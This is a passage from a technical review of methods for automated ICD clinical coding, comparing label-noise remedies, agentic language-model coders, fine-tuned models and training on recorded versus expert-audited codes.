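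**Confident learning** looks for labels that contradict a model's confident predictions. It first calculates the model's average score for a code among patients who have it. If a patient without the code scores higher than that average, the method flags the code as missing. In the back pain example, every note with a spinal diagnosis scores 70%. If that is above the average, the method will flag the wrong code as missing from the other 30% of notes.

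Yang, Triendl and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing label noise for electronic health records*, tested three methods that don't require clean training data. Label smoothing replaces a firm "yes" or "no" with a slightly less certain label. Mix-up blends the data and labels of different patients. Neighbour consistency encourages the model to give similar patients similar predictions.

In one experiment, researchers trained models to recognise COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs. They deliberately mislabelled randomly chosen patients, changing 10% to 40% of the positive labels to negative and 0.5% of the negative labels to positive. Methods for handling label errors improved performance, especially when the labels were noisy. But because the errors were random, the experiment provides little evidence of how the methods would perform at a hospital whose coders leave out the same conditions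 every time.

None of these methods could repair such omissions on its own. With typical settings, label smoothing would raise the probability the anaemia model learns from 39% to about 41%, still far below 60%. Neighbour consistency would not help if coders had missed the condition in the neighbours too.

Little of the earlier research reviewed by Wei and colleagues dealt with clinical coding. They attribute the errors in the five language studies they found to de-identification, data entry and system faults, automatic labelling (in two studies), and disagreement between annotators. One of the five used loss correction to predict preterm birth, and it needed a clean dataset.

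Two more recent studies ran tests on coded records, one for sepsis and one for opioid addiction, but neither compared its results with a new expert review. There appears to be no published test of co-teaching or confident learning against audited ICD codes.

### Combining old and new code versions

More data can reduce random errors, especially for rare codes. Hospitals have many older records, but these often use an earlier ICD version. Liu and Nguyen (2026), in *Bridging the Version Gap*, found a way to use these records without translating the codes.

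Their model reads the patient's notes and the official description of each code. It can therefore learn when an ICD-9 code and an ICD-10 code describe similar conditions, even though fewer than a quarter of ICD-9 codes have an exact match. They trained it on three MIMIC datasets, two coded in ICD-9 and one in ICD-10.

| ICD-10 codes tested | Measure | ICD-10 training only | ICD-9 data added |
|---|---|---|---|
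| 18,000 rare codes | Micro F1 | 8.4 | 10.7 |
| 8,000 frequent codes | Macro F1 | 27.9 | 29.9 |
| 8,000 frequent codes | Micro F1 | 57.5 | 58.0 |

Liu and Nguyen describe the first gain as 27%, which is correct as a proportion, but in absolute terms the model's very poor performance on rare codes improved only slightly. Even a small improvement is useful, because rare codes make up about 70% of the ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV.

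This method doesn't correct any labels. All the records came from the same Boston hospital, and Liu and Nguyen scored the model against the hospital's recorded codes. If the hospital's coders had the same habits before and after the change to ICD-10, the extra data would reinforce those habits in the model.

### Asking the physician automatically

None of these methods can recover a diagnosis that nobody wrote down. A coder would query the physician, as the coder in the hip fracture case did about the anaemia. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (Cohen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a language model could send such queries while the record is still being prepared.

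The model first drafts a code list from a transcript of the visit. It then generates one question of up to 20 words, receives an answer of up to five words and revises the list. It can repeat this several times, or generate no question if none seems useful.

Cohen and colleagues tested the process on 3,000 real primary-care visits, with the same language model also simulating the physician. Asking one question raised F1 from 31.4 to 38.7, three raised it to 43.0, and five raised it to 44.3. Most of the gain came from the first three questions, which matters because physicians already complain about how many queries they get.

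But the simulated physician could see the correct answers. Cohen and colleagues gave it the codes from the actual bill, with their descriptions. The only restriction was that it could not write the codes in its replies. A real physician might be busy, mistaken or unwilling to answer. The researchers acknowledge that their results show the most that such questions could achieve.

The bill may also have been wrong. If the original coder had overlooked a patient's diabetes, a simulated physician who relied on the bill would have no reason to confirm it. If the coder had added a wrong diagnosis, the physician's answer might support it. The experiment could therefore reward the model for reproducing the errors that queries are supposed to fix.

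A smaller test used the expert codes from Yuan and colleagues' outpatient notes. With the original transcripts, five questions raised F1 from 43.9 to 48.2, which was not significantly better than the strongest existing method's 44.9. The questions helped more when Cohen and colleagues deliberately made the transcripts vague. In one version, they replaced explicit facts with phrases such as "same as last time", and the questions raised F1 from 36.8 to 47.5.

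About 9% of the coding questions lowered F1 on the real visits. In both coding and note-writing, the most common fault in harmful exchanges was asking about something already settled. The model also rewrote its output when the answer contained nothing new, or added details that the visit did not support.

Hospitals already use a simpler form of this idea. Cohen and colleagues cite AutoDx, which prompts physicians according to fixed rules and reduces the number of queries from documentation staff by 50% to 60%. Fewer queries save time, but they aren't evidence that the resulting diagnoses are more accurate. A hospital that mainly sends prompts about diagnoses that raise its payments could make the record more complete for those conditions but not for others.

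### What each repair still needs

The remedies make different assumptions, and most of the evidence for them comes from labels that nobody has audited:

| Remedy | What it assumes | Reported result | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 67 audited notes (Yuan and colleagues) | The experts coded correctly | F1 rose from 40.6 to 56.9 | Audited codes from the same experts |
| Positive-unlabelled learning for sepsis (Vogel and Cordier) | Recording does not depend on the costs the model uses | AdaSampling found 89% of coded cases | Recorded codes |
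| Positive-unlabelled learning for opioid disorder (Kumar and colleagues) | Recording is random within each group | Area under the ROC curve rose from 0.969 to 0.971 | Recorded codes, without the disputed patients |
| Smoothing, mix-up and neighbour consistency (Yang and colleagues) | Errors are random | Better predictions | COVID-19 test results |
| Adding ICD-9 records (Liu and Nguyen) | Older records contain useful patterns | F1 on rare codes rose from 8.4 to 10.7 | Recorded codes |
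| Automated queries (Cohen and colleagues) | Physicians can supply the missing facts | F1 rose from 31.4 to 44.3 | Billed codes that the simulated physician could see |

Scores against recorded codes can move in the opposite direction from a model's real accuracy, as they did for the repaired radiology classifier. Software relabelling and style descriptions have the same problem, because a high score may only mean that the model has matched one way of coding.

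A developer therefore needs some audited records whichever remedy they choose, and the number depends on how the records will be used. To estimate a recording rate of about 65% to within five percentage points, the developer needs around 350 patients who have the condition. If the condition affects 2% of stays, a random audit would have to cover about 17,500 stays, which is more than two years of work for one coder. The developer would have to repeat the audit for each hospital with different coding habits.

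Auditing suspicious records first would save time, but the audit must also sample records that look normal. Otherwise, it will miss omissions that the model has learned to treat as correct.

Testing whether a repair worked is much cheaper than making it. Two experts could each code the same 300 hospital stays in about 150 hours of combined work, at four stays an hour. At the pay implied by Searle and colleagues' estimate, that would cost about $5,400, not counting the cost of settling disagreements. Three hundred stays would be too few to measure the error rate for a rare code, but enough to show whether a model's overall F1 had really risen by 10 or 15 points.

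## Do language models that follow the coding rules avoid the problem?

Language models that follow the coding rules avoid part of the problem. A general language model can search the official code index and read the official guidelines, so it needs no training on a hospital's recorded codes and cannot learn the hospital's omissions from them. But it still has to judge which secondary diagnoses to list, often with less of the record than the hospital's coder had. Researchers also mostly score it against recorded codes, so it loses points wherever the coders broke a rule or made a different choice.

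### Looking codes up

Language models that write codes from memory often produce codes that are close but wrong. Cohen and colleagues gave one model the official description of every correct code, but its F1 was still only 44 because it had to recall the codes. For low back pain, it wrote M54.50 where the answer key had M54.5. That mismatch may have arisen because the US catalogue replaced M54.5 with three more specific codes, including M54.50, in October 2021. A system that searched an index of descriptions scored higher.

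*Code Like Humans* describes a system, released as CodeSeeker, that uses the reference works that human coders use. It always copies out passages that might justify a code, then finds matching terms in the alphabetical index, then checks the candidate codes against the guidelines for their chapter, and finally settles conflicts between the codes that remain. When the rules change, a developer can swap in the new documents instead of retraining the model. In a test with a limited set of candidates, the model chose better when it had the codes' descriptions, and better still when it also had the guidelines.

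Most of the system's omissions occurred at the first step. With the open model Qwen3-235B, the candidate codes after that step included 62% of those experts had assigned, and the final list included 47%. It often overlooked abbreviations, drug names and remarks such as "quit smoking".

### One patient, fourteen tool calls

Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a more flexible system in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*. It gives a language model tools for searching the index, opening code entries, reading guidelines and submitting codes, which it can use in any order.

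They describe one case that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 coded this way. A patient had pain in the lower right abdomen, and a scan showed inflammation around the appendix and the nearby bowel. The discharge diagnosis was "colitis vs. acute uncomplicated appendicitis", and the medical history mentioned sleep apnoea.

1. **Search the index.** The model looked up colitis, appendicitis and sleep apnoea.
2. **Check the entry.** It opened the codes under K35 and chose K35.80 for the appendicitis, because the physician had not documented peritonitis.
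3. **Consult the guideline.** It retrieved Section III.C, on uncertain diagnoses, and concluded that it should code both alternatives as if confirmed.
4. **Filter the list.** It left out the swollen lymph nodes and the raised white cell count, which were part of the inflammation.
5. **Submit.** It sent K35.80, K52.9 for the colitis and G47.33 for the sleep apnoea. The software rejects any code that has not come up in an earlier search, so the model can't submit an invented one.

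This took 14 tool calls and 80 seconds. The recorded list had only the appendicitis and the colitis, so the F1 was 0.80.

The model did not follow the rules perfectly. Section II.D, on diagnoses that a physician offers as alternatives, fits the case better than Section III.C, although it leads to the same codes. Whether to code the sleep apnoea is harder to judge, and human coders disagree about the same question. Yock and colleagues call the extra code defensible, but their own instructions allowed codes for past conditions only if staff managed or evaluated them during the stay. If nurses had set up a breathing machine at night, the code would be right. If the condition was only listed in the history, the code probably doesn't belong.

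### Rare codes, common codes and injuries

Yock and colleagues compared their system with CodeSeeker and with PLM-ICD, the older classifier, which they trained on recorded codes from MIMIC-IV. They chose 150 discharge summaries so that rare codes were well represented. A rare code had at most 100 training examples and a common one had more than 1,000. A second set of 153 summaries tested the codes for injuries, poisonings and external causes, such as a fall. The table gives micro F1 against the recorded codes:

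| System | All chapters: rare | Uncommon | Common | Injury and cause: rare | Uncommon | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.656 | 0.256 | 0.375 | 0.435 |
| CodeSeeker with Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| Free choice of tools, Opus 4.6 | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 | 0.276 | 0.363 | 0.280 |

CodeSeeker scored 0.560 on rare codes without ever training on this hospital's lists. It can't have agreed with the coders by copying them, so the score is better evidence of accuracy than the same score from PLM-ICD would be. The reference works alone don't explain the result, since CodeSeeker scored only 0.341 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in place of Opus 4.6. But tools did help in the free-choice system, where removing them cut Opus 4.6's score on rare codes from 0.354 to 0.182.

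Yock and colleagues attribute CodeSeeker's near-zero scores on injuries to its fixed search, which could not find the paired codes for how and where an injury happened. That doesn't explain why it also missed the injuries themselves. *Code Like Humans* had already reported a related weakness in index search, which often failed to return the right entries for injuries even with the experts' own passages as search terms.

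The free-choice system could search a separate index of external causes, which helped. But among the codes it missed, 66% of injury codes and about 80% or more of external-cause codes had never come up in any search.

Some of those misses reflect local reporting practice rather than mistakes. External-cause codes are usually optional for American coders, yet 123 of the 153 summaries had a code for the place where the event happened. The Boston hospital evidently reported such codes routinely, which a model could not learn from the national rules.

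Yock and colleagues dealt with this by making external-cause codes mandatory in the model's instructions. They also told it to use the code for an unspecified place when the note names none, although the official guidelines tell coders not to. A system can therefore have the full official guidelines and still follow its developer's own rules in the prompt.

Checking an entry also did little to prevent false positives. Each model had already looked up 74% to 95% of its wrong codes in the Tabular List, where an entry explains what a code means but not whether a particular patient's condition mattered enough to code.

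### What does the classifier's lead on common codes show?

PLM-ICD led CodeSeeker by five points on common codes. It may have learned which codes this hospital's coders tend to list, or it may predict codes well once it has seen them more than a thousand times.

Common codes also seem to be easier in general. Opus 4.6 in the free-choice system had no training on these lists, but its F1 was 0.22 higher on common codes than on rare ones. The difference for the PLM-ICD classifier was 0.43, so perhaps half of its improvement from rare to common codes is unrelated to its training examples.

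Tests on other records suggest that much of what PLM-ICD learned is specific to the records it was trained on. When Shing and colleagues ran it on MIMIC-IV, it scored 50.1, slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 with a basic prompt (48.8). But on four sets of outpatient notes, PLM-ICD scored between 11 and 30, while Opus 4.8 scored between 29 and 48.

*From Documents to Spans* reports that PLM-ICD found 65% of the experts' codes on a public set of outpatient notes, but listed about five codes for every one the experts listed. It was still producing the long code lists typical of hospital stays. Inpatient coders also write long lists, so this learned behavior doesn't prove that the classifier picked up the quirks of one hospital.

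MDACE, the expert-coded set from the same Boston hospital, is a better test because other coders supplied the answers. The classifier still led there, which suggests that its lead doesn't come only from the original coders' habits. PLM-ICD scored 0.48 against 0.43 for *Code Like Humans* with Qwen3-235B, and in *From Documents to Spans* the classifier led a GPT-5 version by 54.8 to 46.0.

This favours the simpler explanation that more examples help, or that PLM-ICD has learned from the hospital's patients and note templates. But MDACE's coders could compare their lists with the hospital's, so some of the hospital's coding habits may have carried over into MDACE. *Code Like Humans* attributes the lead mainly to training on data from the same hospital, and says that cleaner data from another hospital might have changed the result.

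To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a second copy of PLM-ICD at another American hospital, with the same number of examples for each code. They could then test both copies on the same Boston summaries, scoring them against both the recorded codes and codes assigned by outside auditors. If the Boston copy led by six points on the recorded codes but had no lead on the audited ones, those six points would reflect the Boston hospital's coding habits. If both copies beat CodeSeeker on the audited codes, the training examples would be the more likely reason for PLM-ICD's advantage.

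The Taiwanese study by Dai and colleagues used part of this design. It tested one hospital's model on new summaries coded there by eleven coders and on summaries coded at a second hospital by three. But it did not train a model at the second hospital or include an outside audit.

### Training a language model on recorded codes

*Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, from June 2026, took the opposite approach to CodeSeeker. It gave small open models no index and no guidelines, and trained them on MIMIC's recorded codes. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on MIMIC-IV, with all codes that had enough examples:

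| Stage | What the model learns from | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt | Nothing new | 3.0 |
| Fine-tuning | Discharge summaries with their recorded codes | 52.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | The F1 of its own lists against the recorded codes | 58.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | The same, plus reminders of codes it had missed | 58.7 |
| PLM-ICD, for comparison | Discharge summaries with their recorded codes | 59.6 |

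Fine-tuning accounts for most of the gain. It teaches the model the required answer format and how often coders use each code. The paper calls these frequencies an "empirical code prior", and they also reflect the coders' omissions.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes eight code lists for each summary. Each list earns its F1 as a reward, and training compares it with the rest of the group:

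advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the coder of the hip fracture case had overlooked the diabetes, the record would list only the fracture, the anaemia and the high blood pressure. A list with those three codes would score 1.00, and a list that correctly added the diabetes would score 0.86. If the model wrote four lists of each kind, the incomplete ones would get an advantage of +1 and the correct ones −1, so training would make the correct list less likely.

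Omitting the diabetes code from one record does little harm, because the model will still be rewarded for predicting it on other records. The harm comes from conditions that coders usually omit. Adding a code raises the expected F1 only if the chance that it was recorded is more than about half the current F1. For a model with an F1 near 0.59, the threshold is roughly 30%.

If coders record 65% of anaemia cases, a patient with a 60% chance of anaemia has about a 39% chance of being coded for it, and the model does best by listing it. If coders record only 40% of cases, the chance drops to 24%, and the model does best by leaving anaemia out.

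The hints present the codes the model missed as definitely applying to the patient, although nobody had audited those codes. If about a fifth of MIMIC-IV's codes have no support in the discharge summary, some hints train the model to list conditions it can't find in the text.

So training on recorded codes very probably reintroduces coding habits. The study can't show how strongly, because it scored every model against the same hospital's codes. It also tested only models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

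### Training on short passages

*From Documents to Spans*, from March 2026, tries to use the knowledge in MIMIC-IV without reproducing its coders' habits. The researchers started with the passages that Llama-3.3-70B had found to support the recorded codes, and dropped codes that had no such passage. They kept up to ten passages per code and added terms from the official index. For rare codes, Llama wrote new passages modelled on those of neighbouring codes, such as the code for the same fracture on the other side of the body. It then checked whether each new passage sounded natural and supported its code, and replaced those that failed.

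A smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, first learned to match 200,000 such passages to codes. It then trained on 248 complete documents with expert codes, mixed with more passages. The table compares its micro F1 with that of other methods:

| Method | Training data | MDACE | Outpatient notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | About 120,000 documents, mostly MIMIC-IV | 54.8 | 21.0 |
| Llama 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | The same documents | 47.0 | 47.9 |
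| Llama 8B, fine-tuning with evidence for each code | The same documents | 55.7 | 53.6 |
| Llama 8B, passages first | 200,000 passages and 248 documents | 57.2 | 67.3 |
| *Code Like Humans* with GPT-5 | None | 46.0 | 57.2 |

The design suits the problem of undercoding because each passage is paired with a code that somebody listed. The model can learn from these passages what "Hx of CVA" means without learning to leave out old strokes. It learns which codes to list almost entirely from the 248 expert-coded documents.

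However, those documents also reflect particular coding habits. The same experts coded the outpatient test notes, which may explain part of the ten-point lead over GPT-5 on those notes. On MDACE, most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning came from showing the model evidence for each code. Adding the passages raised the score by only another 1.5 points, though it cut training time from 264 hours to 22.

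### Habits without training

A developer can also reintroduce local coding habits without changing the language model. Yock and colleagues added PLM-ICD's suggestions to their system and told the language model to submit each one unless the note clearly contradicted it. Opus 4.6 then searched the index 31% less and did worse on rare codes, while GPT-5.2 did better.

*Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (2026) describes a cheaper hybrid, in which a trained model proposes ten codes and a language model helps with only some diagnoses. A code that past coders rarely used may never make that list. In *MedDCR* (2025), AI agents design the coding workflow and keep a memory of earlier designs. If they judge those designs by recorded codes, the workflow they choose will tend to match the habits of the coders who recorded them.

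*LearnActCoder* (Ghaffari, Sen and colleagues, 2026) stores coding habits in plain English. One copy of GPT-5 proposes codes and another reviews them. After a trial on 25 summaries, the model compares its lists with the recorded codes and writes a lesson for each type of mistake. Lessons about missed codes go to the proposer, and lessons about extra codes go to the reviewer.

On 250 MIMIC-IV stays, the reviewer's lessons raised precision from 36.1 to 40.3 and lowered recall from 48.0 to 44.8, with no significant change in F1. If the hospital's coders had often overlooked diabetes, GPT-5's correct diabetes codes would have counted as over-coding, and the reviewer would have learned to reject them. A supervisor can still read such a lesson and delete it, which is impossible with a habit stored in a model's weights. Ghaffari and colleagues recommend that hospitals build the reviewer's memory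 from audited mistakes.

### What one document cannot show

Ghaffari and colleagues also had GPT-5 sort 1,028 mismatches from the trial by cause. It attributed 24.9% to gaps in the documentation, typically because the discharge summary did not seem to support the recorded code. They call this an "apparent single-document information ceiling". Among the codes the model had missed, the share was 44% (243 of 551). These include procedure codes, which often depend on billing details that no discharge summary contains.

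No professional coder checked the sorting. A model that missed a line about diabetes the first time may miss it again when explaining the mistake, so the real share could be lower.

A system that follows the rules has to leave out any code it can't support, and loses a point each time. PLM-ICD can guess such codes, and its guesses will be best for common ones because it was trained on data showing which conditions usually occur together. Guessing may therefore account for some of its lead on those codes. Access to more of the chart would help the rule-following system, and Ghaffari and colleagues suggest letting the model search it.

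### Why researchers still use recorded codes

Recorded codes need no extra labelling and cover thousands of conditions, while audited sets are small. MDACE, for example, has 302 hospital charts. If a code appears 100 times in 120,000 stays, a random sample of that size will usually contain no example of it, so CodeSeeker's success on rare codes would be hard to confirm on MDACE. *Code Like Humans* notes that no public dataset covers the whole catalogue, so nobody can yet test the method's main advantage properly.

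The published tests also lag behind model releases. The rule-following results come from Opus 4.6, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and several open models. Opus 4.8, which Shing and colleagues tested without a code index, appears to be the newest model in any published coding comparison. A later model may well search more thoroughly and choose better among the codes it finds.
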